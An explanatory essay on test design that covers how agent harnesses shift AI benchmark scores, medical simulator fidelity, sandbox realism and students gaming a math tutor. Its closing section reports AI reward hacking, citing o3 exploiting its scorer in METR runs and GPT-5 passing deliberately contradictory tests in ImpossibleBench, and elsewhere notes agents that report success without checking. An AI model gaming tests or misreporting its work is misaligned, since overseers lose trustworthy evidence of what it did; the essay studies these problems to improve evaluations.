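| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

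At the maximum reasoning setting, changing only the harness changed the score by about 36 points. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, and at a lower cost.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the cause in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. According to OpenAI, the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in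 this explanation, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support it.

The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all played through the same interface. The 99.9% is evidence of what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. News reports nevertheless compared the 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison. The like-for-like gap, between 7.8% and 62.7%, is still large.

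It is less clear which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize says a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. However, the human testers remembered their thoughts between moves, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions in that respect. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at the maximum setting used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and says those results describe the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

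A harness can also raise scores almost to the maximum. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This is the vendor's own figure, so it deserves caution. If it is accurate, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the two models when each has a suitable harness.

### How much the harness matters elsewhere

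The harness can also have a large effect on coding benchmark scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. It also cites swings of nearly 48 points for a single model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists reported scores for GPT-4o that range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The Claude range combines two versions of the model, so the effect of the harness may be even smaller than the range suggests.

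Most such figures come from single runs, so some of the differences could be chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared ways for a model to call its tools on 15 of τ-bench's shop tasks. Across these, GPT-4o's average reward ranged from 0.400 to 0.667, a difference of four tasks. The ReAct format was the worst for all three models tested. But when the researchers repeated one combination unchanged, its score moved from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference half the size of the biggest effect.

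In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. They repeated many of the runs unchanged and used these reruns as the baseline for comparison throughout. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each of four models passed in each run.

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 |
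| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 24, 23 | 21, 20 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 23, 24 | 26, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 11, 10 | 15, 13 |

No harness scored highest with every model. Swapping the harness changed the result on a median of 13% of these tasks, and rerunning the same harness also changed it on a median of 13%. On the larger set of easier tasks, most differences between two harnesses were within 5 points.

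The harness did affect scores for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. Liu and Han link the deficit to answers that hit a length limit, which OpenCode does not let the model continue. A student whose text box is too small faces a similar problem. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

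A poor connection between a harness and a benchmark can lower scores more than the harness's design does. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two harnesses supplied a version of a programming tool that differed from the grader's. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt part of the project with that version, and the grader then crashed.

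Apart from such accidents, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that the harness had small effects on scores. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. One model, Inkling, lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in one harness, while the other two models' scores barely changed. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking work, likewise found that the harness had a modest effect on quality and a substantial one on running time.

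ARC-AGI-3 may be so sensitive to the harness because the model has to remember what it has learned. A coding agent that forgets something can usually open the file again, but a player who forgets how a switch works may have to use more moves to find out. Two studies cited in Liu and Han's review also suggest this. One found that better memory management nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could read only 20,000 tokens at a time. The other found that capable models with only a command line did as well as those with a richer set of tools, and at lower cost.

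The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are less sensitive to their harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. With a looser pass mark, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73), but this relationship disappeared when models were scored by the share of tasks on which they earned full credit (+0.16).

The harness can also change conclusions about whether an agent follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 banking cases in each of five harnesses. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant of the four when the harness included a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). Another model's results hardly depended on the harness. The evidence that the harness's effect differs between models is only suggestive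 (p = 0.07).

### One harness for all, or each developer's best

The argument for a single harness is that it holds everything except the model constant. If every developer uses its own, a higher score may come from a better model, better engineering, or more time spent tuning on that test. Smaller developers would be at a disadvantage. A single harness also lets readers compare a new model with last year's, as long as nobody changes the harness in between.

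OpenAI argues for letting developers choose because a generic harness does not treat models equally. It trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning, so a test that discards the reasoning measures them under conditions few users will encounter. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's trajectories lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A harness that ignores every model's special features therefore favors the models that depend on them least, much as a test taken with an unfamiliar keyboard favors students who type little.

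Which side is right depends on the claim. Xuan and colleagues advise holding the harness fixed when comparing models and treating it as part of the product when comparing finished products. This covers most cases, but not that of a safety evaluator who wants to show that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. A shared harness is a poor choice there, because a low score may only mean that the interface hindered the model. Supporting that claim requires the best harness that the evaluator, or a determined attacker, could build.

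ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of result with clear labels. Getting both is easier with agents than with schoolchildren, who would remember what they had learned about balloons when they moved to the second interface.

Anyone who picks the best harness for each model also has to allow for luck. If three harnesses are equally good and repeated runs of each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score from one run of each will be about 1.3 points above the true score on average. *Harness-Bench* avoids this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring the gain on another, and it keeps tasks with the same grading template in the same set.

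## Medical simulators and how realistic a test must be

A test can misjudge an examinee because of its controls, or because its simulated world leaves out something that affects real decisions. Medical educators have studied this problem for decades, because they cannot let trainees learn or be tested only on seriously ill patients.

### A mannequin and an order sheet

One kind of medical simulator is a mannequin with a pulse, recorded heart sounds and a chest that rises and falls. Trainees can examine it, insert tubes and give it drugs while an instructor watches.

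The last stage of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), Step 3, uses a very different kind of simulation. It includes 13 or 14 simulated cases, according to USMLE's *Step 3 Score Report* (2026). The candidate reads a short description of a patient on a screen, types orders for tests and treatments, and moves a clock forward. Nothing happens until she does. Test results arrive after the delay they would have in a hospital, and the patient may get better or worse in the meantime. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser's chapter in Drasgow reports that the software recognizes nearly 9,000 terms for more than 2,300 tests and treatments. Because the candidate types her orders, she has no menu of sensible options to remind her what to do.

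Physical fidelity is how closely a simulation looks and feels like the real thing, and psychological fidelity is how closely the thinking and decisions it requires match those of the real task. The mannequin has much more physical fidelity than the order sheet, but a trainee who uses it only to practice inserting a tube makes few of the decisions that a doctor in charge of a patient must make. The licensing candidate has to choose which test comes first, whether to treat before the results are back, and when to check on the patient again.

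The exam also departs from real hospitals on purpose. According to USMLE's *Computer-based Case Simulations*, candidates must not assume that a nurse will attach a heart monitor, even where one normally would, so a missing monitor means the candidate forgot it. Patients have agreed in advance to every available procedure unless a message says otherwise, so the cases give almost no evidence of whether a doctor asks for consent. The exam is not presented as a measure of skills that need human contact, such as taking a patient's history or giving emotional support.

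### How the software scores a case

In one practice case, a 65-year-old man arrives with sudden chest pain and can hardly breathe. He has a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest collapses a lung and presses on the heart. The doctor should release the air with a needle at once, then insert a chest tube and confirm with an x-ray that the lung has expanded again. The table gives some of the published scoring examples.

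| Raises the score | Lowers the score | Has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the chest and heart | Not examining the chest | Painkillers |
| Needle as soon as the examination points to trapped air | Admitting him to the hospital before treating him | Complete blood count |
| Chest tube after the needle | CT scan before the lung has expanded | Intravenous fluids |
| X-ray after the tube | X-ray before he is stable | Bronchodilators |

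Ordering the same x-ray raises the candidate's score after treatment but lowers it before treatment, because the patient could die while waiting for it. As with the bulldozed coal plant in SimCityEDU, the scorer has to know the state of the simulation when the examinee acted. In some cases the candidate should watch and wait, and she loses credit for ordering aggressive treatment.

The score depends on what the candidate did, not on what happened to the patient. According to the chapter in Drasgow, a patient may recover even though the candidate scored poorly for failing to rule out a dangerous diagnosis. Since January 2019, most candidates have not had to enter a final diagnosis either, according to ECFMG, which certifies foreign medical graduates in the United States.

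The examiners have used two scoring methods. The first was regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce experts' ratings of a sample of performances. Suppose the fitted formula is

rating = 2 + 0.5 × (helpful orders) − 1 × (harmful orders).

A candidate with six helpful orders and no harmful ones gets 5, and one with six helpful and two harmful gets 3. The actual models had as few as six or seven variables. The examiners later switched to rules that experts state directly, for example that a candidate who has not ordered a chest x-ray by the fourth hour cannot score above 3.

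Rules are easier to inspect and dispute than regression scores, but they may depend more on who writes them. In one study that the chapter describes, regression scores built from separate panels of experts agreed closely. In a later one, scores from different groups' rules correlated only moderately, though the difference might have come from how the researchers questioned the experts. Evaluators who write rubrics for AI agents could check for this dependence by asking two groups to write rules for the same task and scoring the same trajectories with each set.

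Candidates also do better and work faster after the first few cases of the day. The software shuffles the order of the cases, so the later ones are not easier on average. Medical skill does not improve within an hour, so candidates must be getting used to the simulation or pacing themselves better.

Scoring can also change what examinees do. Two of the chapter's three authors asked people to think aloud while using a simulated form for hospital admission orders. Several said they would need to know the scoring rules first, because the rules would determine what they ordered. An older USMLE exam used actors as patients and gave credit for each important fact a candidate drew out. Candidates memorized lists of questions and asked as many as they had time for. This made the interviews unrealistic even though the actors were realistic, so the examiners began scoring what candidates wrote down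 afterwards.

### Simple and costly simulators

Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared simple simulators with costly, realistic ones. The studies covered three kinds of skill: listening to the heart and lungs, surgical techniques, and managing complex emergencies such as a cardiac arrest. Both kinds of simulator consistently improved performance compared with no training. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the realistic simulators, and the average differences were only 1% to 2%.

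Hamstra and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, proposed that medical educators replace the word "fidelity" with two terms, physical resemblance and functional task alignment, and put less emphasis on the first. Functional task alignment is how well the simulator's workings correspond to the setting where people will use the skill. By this standard, a plain rubber tube could be a good simulator for stitching a blood vessel if it stretched and tore as a vessel does. The proposal would stop a manufacturer from calling a mannequin "high-fidelity" only because it has realistic skin. But the existing distinction between physical and psychological fidelity already lets a designer say what a simulation is faithful to.

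All of this evidence concerns training, so it supports claims about testing only indirectly. If two simulators teach equally well, learners probably practiced much the same skills on both. But a training study compares group averages, while a test has to rank individuals correctly or place them on the right side of a pass mark. A simple simulator might raise everyone's skill as much as a realistic one would and still rank trainees poorly, for instance because its tasks are so easy that good and excellent trainees get similar scores.

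*Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills* (Vermylen, Cohen and Cook, 2025) combined studies of simulation training in which trainees work toward a set standard of competence. Compared with other simulation training, this approach had a large effect on skill but only small effects on how trainees behaved in practice and on their patients.

### Whether simulator scores predict work with patients

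Measurement specialists use the term "extrapolation" for the step from a test score to performance outside the test. According to the chapter in Drasgow, test makers often support this step with "good intentions and the appearance of similarity". The best evidence comes from comparing the same people's scores on the test and outside it.

*Simulation versus real-world performance* (Weersink, Hall and colleagues, 2019) compared how emergency medicine residents at a Canadian university performed in simulated and real emergencies. Each resident managed up to four simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest caused by bleeding. Supervising physicians rated the residents on real emergencies using the same form as in the simulations, judging how far they could trust each resident to work without help. Residents' average ratings in the two settings had a correlation of 0.63.

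Only 17 of the 28 residents recruited had enough data, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.85. The residents ranged from first-year to fifth-year, and some of the correlation may exist only because senior residents do better in both settings. The real cases also differed from the simulated ones, and residents had a say in which real cases a supervisor rated. That may be why the average rating was higher in the hospital (4.19) than in the simulator (3.34).

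In their written comments, supervisors in the hospital focused mostly on leadership, overall management and dealing with families and colleagues, while raters in the simulator focused on details such as how quickly the resident started pacing the heart. The hospital cases may have required skills that the simulated ones hardly tested.

A crossover trial with physiotherapy candidates, *Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia*, found a correlation of 0.51 between simulated and real assessments. The odds of passing the real assessment were 7.9 times as high for candidates who had passed the simulated one. If 90% of those who passed the simulation also passed with real patients, about 53% of those who failed it would too, though the data are consistent with anything from 27% to 78%. Even at the low end, an examiner who relied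 on the simulation alone would turn away many people who could do the job.

The largest study concerns the licensing cases. *An Examination of the Associations Among USMLE Step 3 Scores* (2022) followed 275,392 physicians who had passed Step 3 to see whether a state medical board later disciplined them, adjusting for their scores on the earlier licensing exams. The last column is based on an assumed discipline rate of 100 in 10,000 for physicians with an average score.

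| Step 3 score | Fall in the odds of discipline for a score one standard deviation higher | Disciplined per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Case simulations | 11% | 89 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 17% | 83 |
| Total | 23% | 77 |

The simulations resemble a doctor's work more closely than multiple-choice questions do, yet they predicted discipline less well, probably in part because a score from 13 or 14 tasks contains more random error than one from hundreds of questions. Discipline is also an odd measure of patient management, because boards act on many kinds of bad behavior. And the study leaves out everyone who failed, which weakens any observed link between scores and later conduct.

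A second study, reported by USMLE, used a measure closer to medical skill. In nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania, patients whose doctors had higher licensing scores were less likely to die and went home sooner. Those scores come from the whole series of exams, so the result is only weak evidence about the simulations in particular.

These studies support the modest claim that a medical simulation can measure something relevant to real practice. None of them varied how realistic the simulation was, so they don't show whether a more lifelike one would have predicted real practice better.

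### What fidelity means for an AI agent

An AI agent's test environment is usually a sandbox, an isolated copy or imitation of a system where mistakes do no harm outside. Physical fidelity is how closely the files, commands and web pages look like the real ones. Psychological fidelity depends on whether the agent faces the same decisions with the same information as in the real system. "Psychological" is an awkward word for software, and "functional task alignment" may fit better. Five features of the environment largely determine this alignment.

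| Feature | Question for the evaluator | Decision that may disappear if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| System state | Are records as incomplete and contradictory as real ones? | Which record to trust |
| Error messages | Do tools fail as often, and as unhelpfully, as real ones? | Whether to retry, investigate or stop |
| Delays | Do some results arrive late or not at all? | Whether to wait, check or carry on |
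| Other actors | Do other people and programs change things or give orders? | Whom to obey, and when to look again |
| Consequences | Do mistakes cause damage that lasts into later steps? | Whether to make a backup or ask first |

A test that leaves out a single realistic feature, such as server delays, can hide large differences between agents. Suppose a shop's agent pays refunds through a server that fails to reply in time to 2% of requests, and half of those refunds have in fact gone through. An agent that sends the request again will pay 100 customers twice in every 10,000 refunds. A careful agent will check whether the first payment went through before trying again. If the sandbox's server always replies at once, both agents get perfect scores, however many refunds the evaluator runs.

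Examinees can also come to rely on what a simulation leaves out. The actors who play patients usually cannot fake an abnormal heart sound or a swollen liver. The chapter in Drasgow notes that candidates may therefore stop checking for such signs and record them as absent. An agent trained in sandboxes where tools never fail might likewise learn to report success without checking.

*Sociological Fidelity in Healthcare Simulation* (Brazil, 2022) argues that team training should reproduce power, hierarchy and professional boundaries, because these affect how hospital teams perform. For example, a junior doctor may know that a dose is wrong and still say nothing to a senior surgeon. An agent faces a similar choice when someone who claims to be a manager tells it to skip a security check, and a sandbox with one polite user would not test how it responds.

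Permissions in an agent test work like consent in the licensing cases. If the sandbox lets the agent do anything, the evaluator cannot learn whether the agent would have asked before acting.

### Comparing simulated and live settings

Two 2026 comparisons described earlier tested one of the five features, other actors, by replacing the language model that played the customer with people. The agents usually did worse with people. Both studies still simulated the shop, so neither could show the effect of a real company's slow servers or untidy records.

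A fuller comparison would give an agent the same tasks in the sandbox and in the live system. Weersink and colleagues could not match their cases, since nobody can order a particular emergency for a particular resident, but an evaluator can copy a real task into a sandbox. The live half should stick to tasks that change nothing or that someone can easily undo. Invented results for 100 tasks might look like this:

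| | Succeeds live | Fails live |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in sandbox | 60 | 18 |
| Fails in sandbox | 4 | 18 |

The agent scores 78% in the sandbox and 64% live, failing 18 tasks only in the live system and 4 only in the sandbox. Since agents' results vary between runs, some mismatches would occur even if the two settings were equally hard, but about half should then be failures in each setting. A split as uneven as 18 to 4 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The evaluator would then read the trajectories of the 18 live-only failures to find out what the sandbox lacked.

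Building a sandbox for every tool takes a lot of work, so some tests have a language model imitate the tool or website instead. The agent sends a command, and the model writes a plausible reply. This makes it easier to test rare or dangerous situations, but the replies may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose an agent cancels an order and then asks for a list of open orders. A real database would leave out the canceled order, but the imitating model may include it. If the agent cancels it again, someone reading the log may think the agent was confused. An imitated website may also produce a convincing page for an address that doesn't exist, which rewards an agent for guessing where a real site would return an error.

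The remedy is to have an ordinary program keep track of the facts and the model write only the wording. In τ²-Bench, simulated customers seem to have made fewer errors when a simulated phone determined what they could report. An evaluator could also use imitated tools only to search for possible failures, then rebuild each suspected failure in a proper sandbox before counting it.

### Networks without defenders

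The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its 32-step simulated network has no active defenders. An intruder in the simulation never has to decide how much activity to risk, judge whether someone has noticed, or decide whether to stop, as an intruder in a defended company would.

An agent's failure on an undefended network is more informative than its success. Defenders would only make the attack harder, so an agent that cannot finish without them would be unlikely to finish on the same network with defenders, given the same tools, time and help. A simulation that is easier than reality in a known way can therefore support a claim that an agent can't do something, as long as the evaluators have tried hard to get the agent's best performance, but it is weak support for a claim that the agent can.

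The opposite holds for a sandbox that is harder than reality. If it lacks the documentation that a real company's staff would have, success is impressive, but failure may mean little. Evaluators should therefore say whether each missing feature is likely to raise or lower the score. Some could do either. For example, a live network has real users, whose ordinary traffic might hide an intruder or get in the way.

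### Choosing which features to reproduce

More realism can make a test worse. The chapter in Drasgow gives the example of a patient's old medical records. Including them would be realistic, but candidates would spend much of their time reading, and the best ones might find grounds for a reasonable action that the scoring rules don't cover. Leaving such things out makes time for extra cases, which usually improve the measurement more.

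The choice can start from the claim, as in evidence-centered design:

1. Write down the claim, including the setting where the agent will work.
2. List the decisions that a good and a bad agent would make differently in that setting.
3. For each decision, list the cues it depends on, meaning the information that should lead the agent one way or the other. People who do the job and logs of past mistakes are the best sources.
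4. Reproduce those cues, with realistic timing and without drawing attention to them.
5. Leave out the rest, then add back a few omitted features in a trial to see whether scores change.

For the claim that an agent can handle a shop's refunds without supervision, the second and third steps might give this:

| Decision | Cues | What the sandbox needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the customer entitled to a refund? | Purchase date, policy, condition of the item | Some records with gaps or conflicting dates |
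| Should the agent send a refund again? | A missing reply, the list of payments | Timeouts, some of them after the payment has gone through |
| Should a person decide? | Amount, unusual circumstances | A colleague who may take hours to answer |
| Does this instruction count? | The sender's account, company rules | Messages from people with different authority |

If the agent works through typed commands, the sandbox doesn't need the shop's logo or page layout. If it works by looking at the screen, the layout becomes a cue, because the agent has to find the right button.

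The list depends on the designer's knowledge of the job, so it will miss cues that experts use without noticing. That is a reason to run the trial in the fifth step and, where it is safe, some tasks in the live system. The procedure also works better for testing skills than dispositions. A missing logo doesn't affect whether a refund is correct, but it might help a model detect that the shop is artificial. A test of how an agent behaves when it believes its actions are real needs a sandbox with the details that make it believable as well as the cues.

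## Cognitive Tutor students who exploited the software

The licensing candidates who memorized lists of questions to ask the actors were responding to the scoring rule rather than to the patient. Researchers who study educational software call this "gaming the system", or getting credit by exploiting the software's features instead of using the skill it teaches or tests.

Ryan Baker's *Gaming the System* dates the first report of students exploiting teaching software to 1973, when they took lessons by teletype. Baker held a contest to name the behavior. Until then, some of his colleagues had called it "sleazing", a high-school student's word that was too rude for most journals.

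### Getting answers out of the tutor

The Cognitive Tutor is a program for school mathematics that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. By 2004, about 5% of American middle and high schools used its courses. The software divides each problem into steps and immediately shows the student whether a step is right. It offers hints, which become more specific until the last one gives the answer. It estimates the student's knowledge of each skill and keeps assigning problems until the estimates are high enough.

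Students found two main ways to get answers without doing the mathematics. Some clicked through the hints as fast as possible until the answer appeared. Others guessed rapidly, typing 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or ticking one box after another in a multiple-choice question until the software accepted one.

A patient student who exploited the software could advance without learning anything, even though it only credited students with a skill if they got a step right on the first try. The tutor eventually ran out of new problems and assigned old ones again, and teachers sometimes moved slow students to the next lesson so that they wouldn't fall too far behind.

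*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes gaming from cheating, which breaks the rules. For example, companies that prepare students for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, openly teach them to make better guesses from the way its questions are written. Most people accept this in an exam, but in a lesson it wastes the student's time.

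### Watching seventy students

The 2004 study followed 70 students aged about 12 to 14, in five classrooms at two schools, through a two-period lesson on drawing scatterplots. The students took similar tests before and after using the tutor. Two observers watched them one at a time for 20 seconds, in an order set before class so that dramatic behavior would not draw extra attention. The observers watched from the corner of an eye while appearing to look at someone else. They made 563 observations, about eight per student, and put each into one of six categories.

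The average score rose from 40% to 71%. Students gamed the system in 3% of the observations and chatted about other things in 11%, but gaming was much more strongly related to the final score.

| Measure | Correlation with the later test |
|---|---|
| Score on the earlier test | 0.32 |
| General achievement in the course | 0.36 |
| Gaming the system | −0.38 |
| Talking about the subject | −0.24 |
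| Talking about other things | −0.19 |
| Doing nothing | −0.08 |
| Other solitary activity, such as reading a magazine | −0.08 |

Baker and colleagues suggest that gaming the software harms learning more than chatting for the same amount of time because students who chat still have to come back to the hard step, while gaming lets them get past it without working through it. Lost working time alone would not explain the difference.

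The eight students who gamed most often averaged 44% on the later test, compared with 78% for the 53 who were never seen gaming. The eight had also started with much less knowledge, so it is fairer to compare them with the 24 of those 53 who started equally low. Those 24 improved from 7% to 68%, while the frequent gamers improved from 8% to 44%. With so few frequent gamers, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

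Each student was also observed only eight times. A student who gamed 5% of the time had about a 34% chance of being caught at least once, so the group of "never" gamers probably included some who did it occasionally. Gaming might only be a sign that a student is struggling, and do no harm itself. The correlation was still −0.34 after the researchers controlled for earlier scores and general achievement, but they had not changed how much anyone gamed, so the study could not establish a cause.

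### Training software to spot gaming

Observers can't sit in every classroom, so the researchers built a detector that works from the tutor's log. *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2005) describes the method. The observers' records supply the labels, and the software computes 26 features of each student action, such as how long it took, which part of the screen it used and how many errors the student had already made on that skill.

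The observers estimated how often each student gamed the software but did not mark individual clicks in the log. The model therefore predicts whether each action is gaming and adds up the predictions for each student. The researchers fitted it so that these totals agreed with the observers' estimates, then tested it on students left out of the training.

By then they had also found that some students gamed the system and still learned. They trained the detector to find only the students who gamed the system and learned poorly. Gaming may be harmless when a student skips to the final hint and studies the answer as a worked example, which can be a sensible way to learn.

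The detector's accuracy measure, A′, is the probability that it correctly identifies the gamer when given one gamer and one non-gamer, where guessing scores 0.5. Within one lesson and one group of students, the detector scored 0.85 at separating harmful gamers from non-gamers and 0.96 at separating harmful gamers from harmless ones. Because learning results helped to define the groups, the detector may partly be recognizing the behavior of students who are failing to learn, whether or not they are gaming.

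The next table gives A′ for harmful gamers and non-gamers when the researchers moved the detector to other students or to another lesson.

| Trained on | Tested on | A′ |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot lesson, 2003 students | Same lesson, 2003 students | 0.85 |
| Scatterplot lesson, 2003 students | Same lesson, 2004 students | 0.76 |
| Scatterplot lesson, 2004 students | Same lesson, 2004 students | 0.92 |
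| Scatterplot lesson, 2004 students | Geometry lesson, 2004 students | 0.55 |
| Geometry lesson, 2004 students | Scatterplot lesson, 2004 students | 0.53 |
| Both lessons, 2004 students | Scatterplot lesson, 2003 students | 0.54 |

The detector worked on new students but was nearly useless on a new lesson, although observers had noticed no difference in how students gamed the two lessons. The screens were different, so the same behavior produced different data. In the scatterplot lesson, the best signs of gaming included several quick actions in a row and a high error rate on pop-up menus. In the geometry lesson, they included repeated requests for help on skills that the student usually got wrong. Baker's group later found that detectors could transfer to new lessons without retraining.

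### Old detectors on new software

A detector can also stop working when the software changes. Levin, Baker and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, using logs from 2005 and 2021, by which time the Cognitive Tutor had become a web program called MATHia.

Two coders labeled the new data by reading clips, short stretches of a student's log lasting at least 20 seconds or 8 actions. Their kappa was 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them then labeled 594 usable clips, of which 31 showed gaming. The older data had 18,737 labels. The researchers computed 153 features from each clip, including time per action, errors on the same step and requests for help. They trained four kinds of model and measured the chance that each would rank a gaming clip above an ordinary one.

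| Model | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The decision tree, a single series of yes-or-no questions about the features, was the oldest and simplest of the four methods and the only one that still worked on the 2021 data. XGBoost, which combines many small trees, scored far below chance, meaning it usually ranked gaming clips below non-gaming ones. The exact figures for 2021 are uncertain because there were only 31 gaming clips, but the drops for the three newer methods are too large to be accidental.

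Levin and colleagues can't say which change caused the drop in performance. One possible cause is that the tutor came to classify more mistakes as common misconceptions over the years, so the same wrong answer might have a different label in 2021. The decision tree used a wider variety of features, and some of them, such as whether the answer was right, kept their meaning.

Experts can write rules instead of training a model. To create one set of rules, researchers studied how experts judged logs from an algebra tutor and turned their reasoning into 13 patterns of behavior. Luc Paquette and Baker compared this approach with machine learning and a hybrid of the two in *Comparing Machine Learning to Knowledge Engineering for Student Behavior Modeling* (2019), and concluded that expert rules are easier to interpret and carry over better to other systems. An expert's rule refers to the purpose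 of an action, such as guessing again without time to think, while a trained model may use any quirk of one lesson's screens that predicts the label. Paquette, Baker and Moskal had already released a detector for public use across tutors in *A System-General Model for the Detection of Gaming the System Behavior* (2018).

Rule-based detectors can also fail. When other researchers applied an existing one directly to new data, the behavior it flagged had no overall relationship with learning, and for a large share of students it was associated with more learning. False alarms can also do harm if they lead the tutor to interrupt a student who is using hints well.

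*Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* builds on the fact that students game some parts of a tutor much more than others. When it estimates a student's tendency to game, its method gives more weight to gaming in places where few other students do it. On three data sets, these estimates were more closely related to learning than the original detector's. The same adjustment would suit AI agents. If nine out of ten models exploit a particular flawed test, exploiting it is weak evidence of a model's general tendency to exploit tests, and is better explained by the flaw in the test.

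### Making the tutor harder to game

Designers first tried to block the behavior. They replaced answers on demand with hints in several stages, put delays between the stages, and in some lessons removed the final hint that gave the answer. Baker reports in *Closing the Loop* that students tended to find new ways to game the redesigned tutors. Delays also slow the majority who use hints properly, and removing the final hint takes away the worked example.

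Later designers tried to detect gaming and respond to it. Several such systems reduced gaming, and some improved learning, but they were time-consuming to build and hard to extend to other lessons. Baker also describes these interventions as often disruptive. Baker and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that if the tutor punishes whatever the detector flags, students have a reason to learn to evade the detector, which will soon stop working.

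A third approach is to redesign the lessons that students game most. Baker, Corbett and colleagues found in *Choices in LE Space* that differences between lessons predicted gaming better than differences between students. They coded 79 ways in which lessons can differ, and a group of these accounted for much of the variation in gaming. Changing those features should reduce gaming without interrupting students, but this needs an experiment, because the features may be correlated with gaming without causing it.

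MATHia now combines delays with a different scoring rule. In 2005, asking for any hint on the first attempt at a step counted as a wrong answer. By 2021, only asking for the final hint did, and a student who got the step right after the first, general hint received full credit, so students no longer lost credit for using help as its designers intended. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* found that game-like versions of lessons did not consistently reduce the harm from exploiting the software, but that students who tend to exploit it may benefit when hints and feedback come only at the end of an activity.

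### AI agents that satisfy the scorer

The equivalent behavior in AI systems is reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the scorer without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent might write a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. As with students, whether this counts as gaming or cheating depends on what the examinee was told. An agent that exploits a loophole reveals a flaw in the test, and if it was explicitly told not to, it also reveals something about how it would behave at work.

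METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) measured how often OpenAI's o3 engaged in reward hacking on two sets of tasks. It did so in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set that tests research engineering, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a larger set of general software tasks. Because the model was the same, the tasks must account for most of the difference, just as exploitation of the Cognitive Tutor depended more on the lesson than on the student. METR suggests the rate was higher on the first set because the model could read the code that scored it.

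Researchers can also build flawed tests on purpose to catch cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate served as its cheating rate. On one version built from SWE-bench problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. That figure measures behavior under strong temptation, not how often the model would cheat in ordinary work. Some passes may also reflect an honest belief that the tests showed what the user really wanted.

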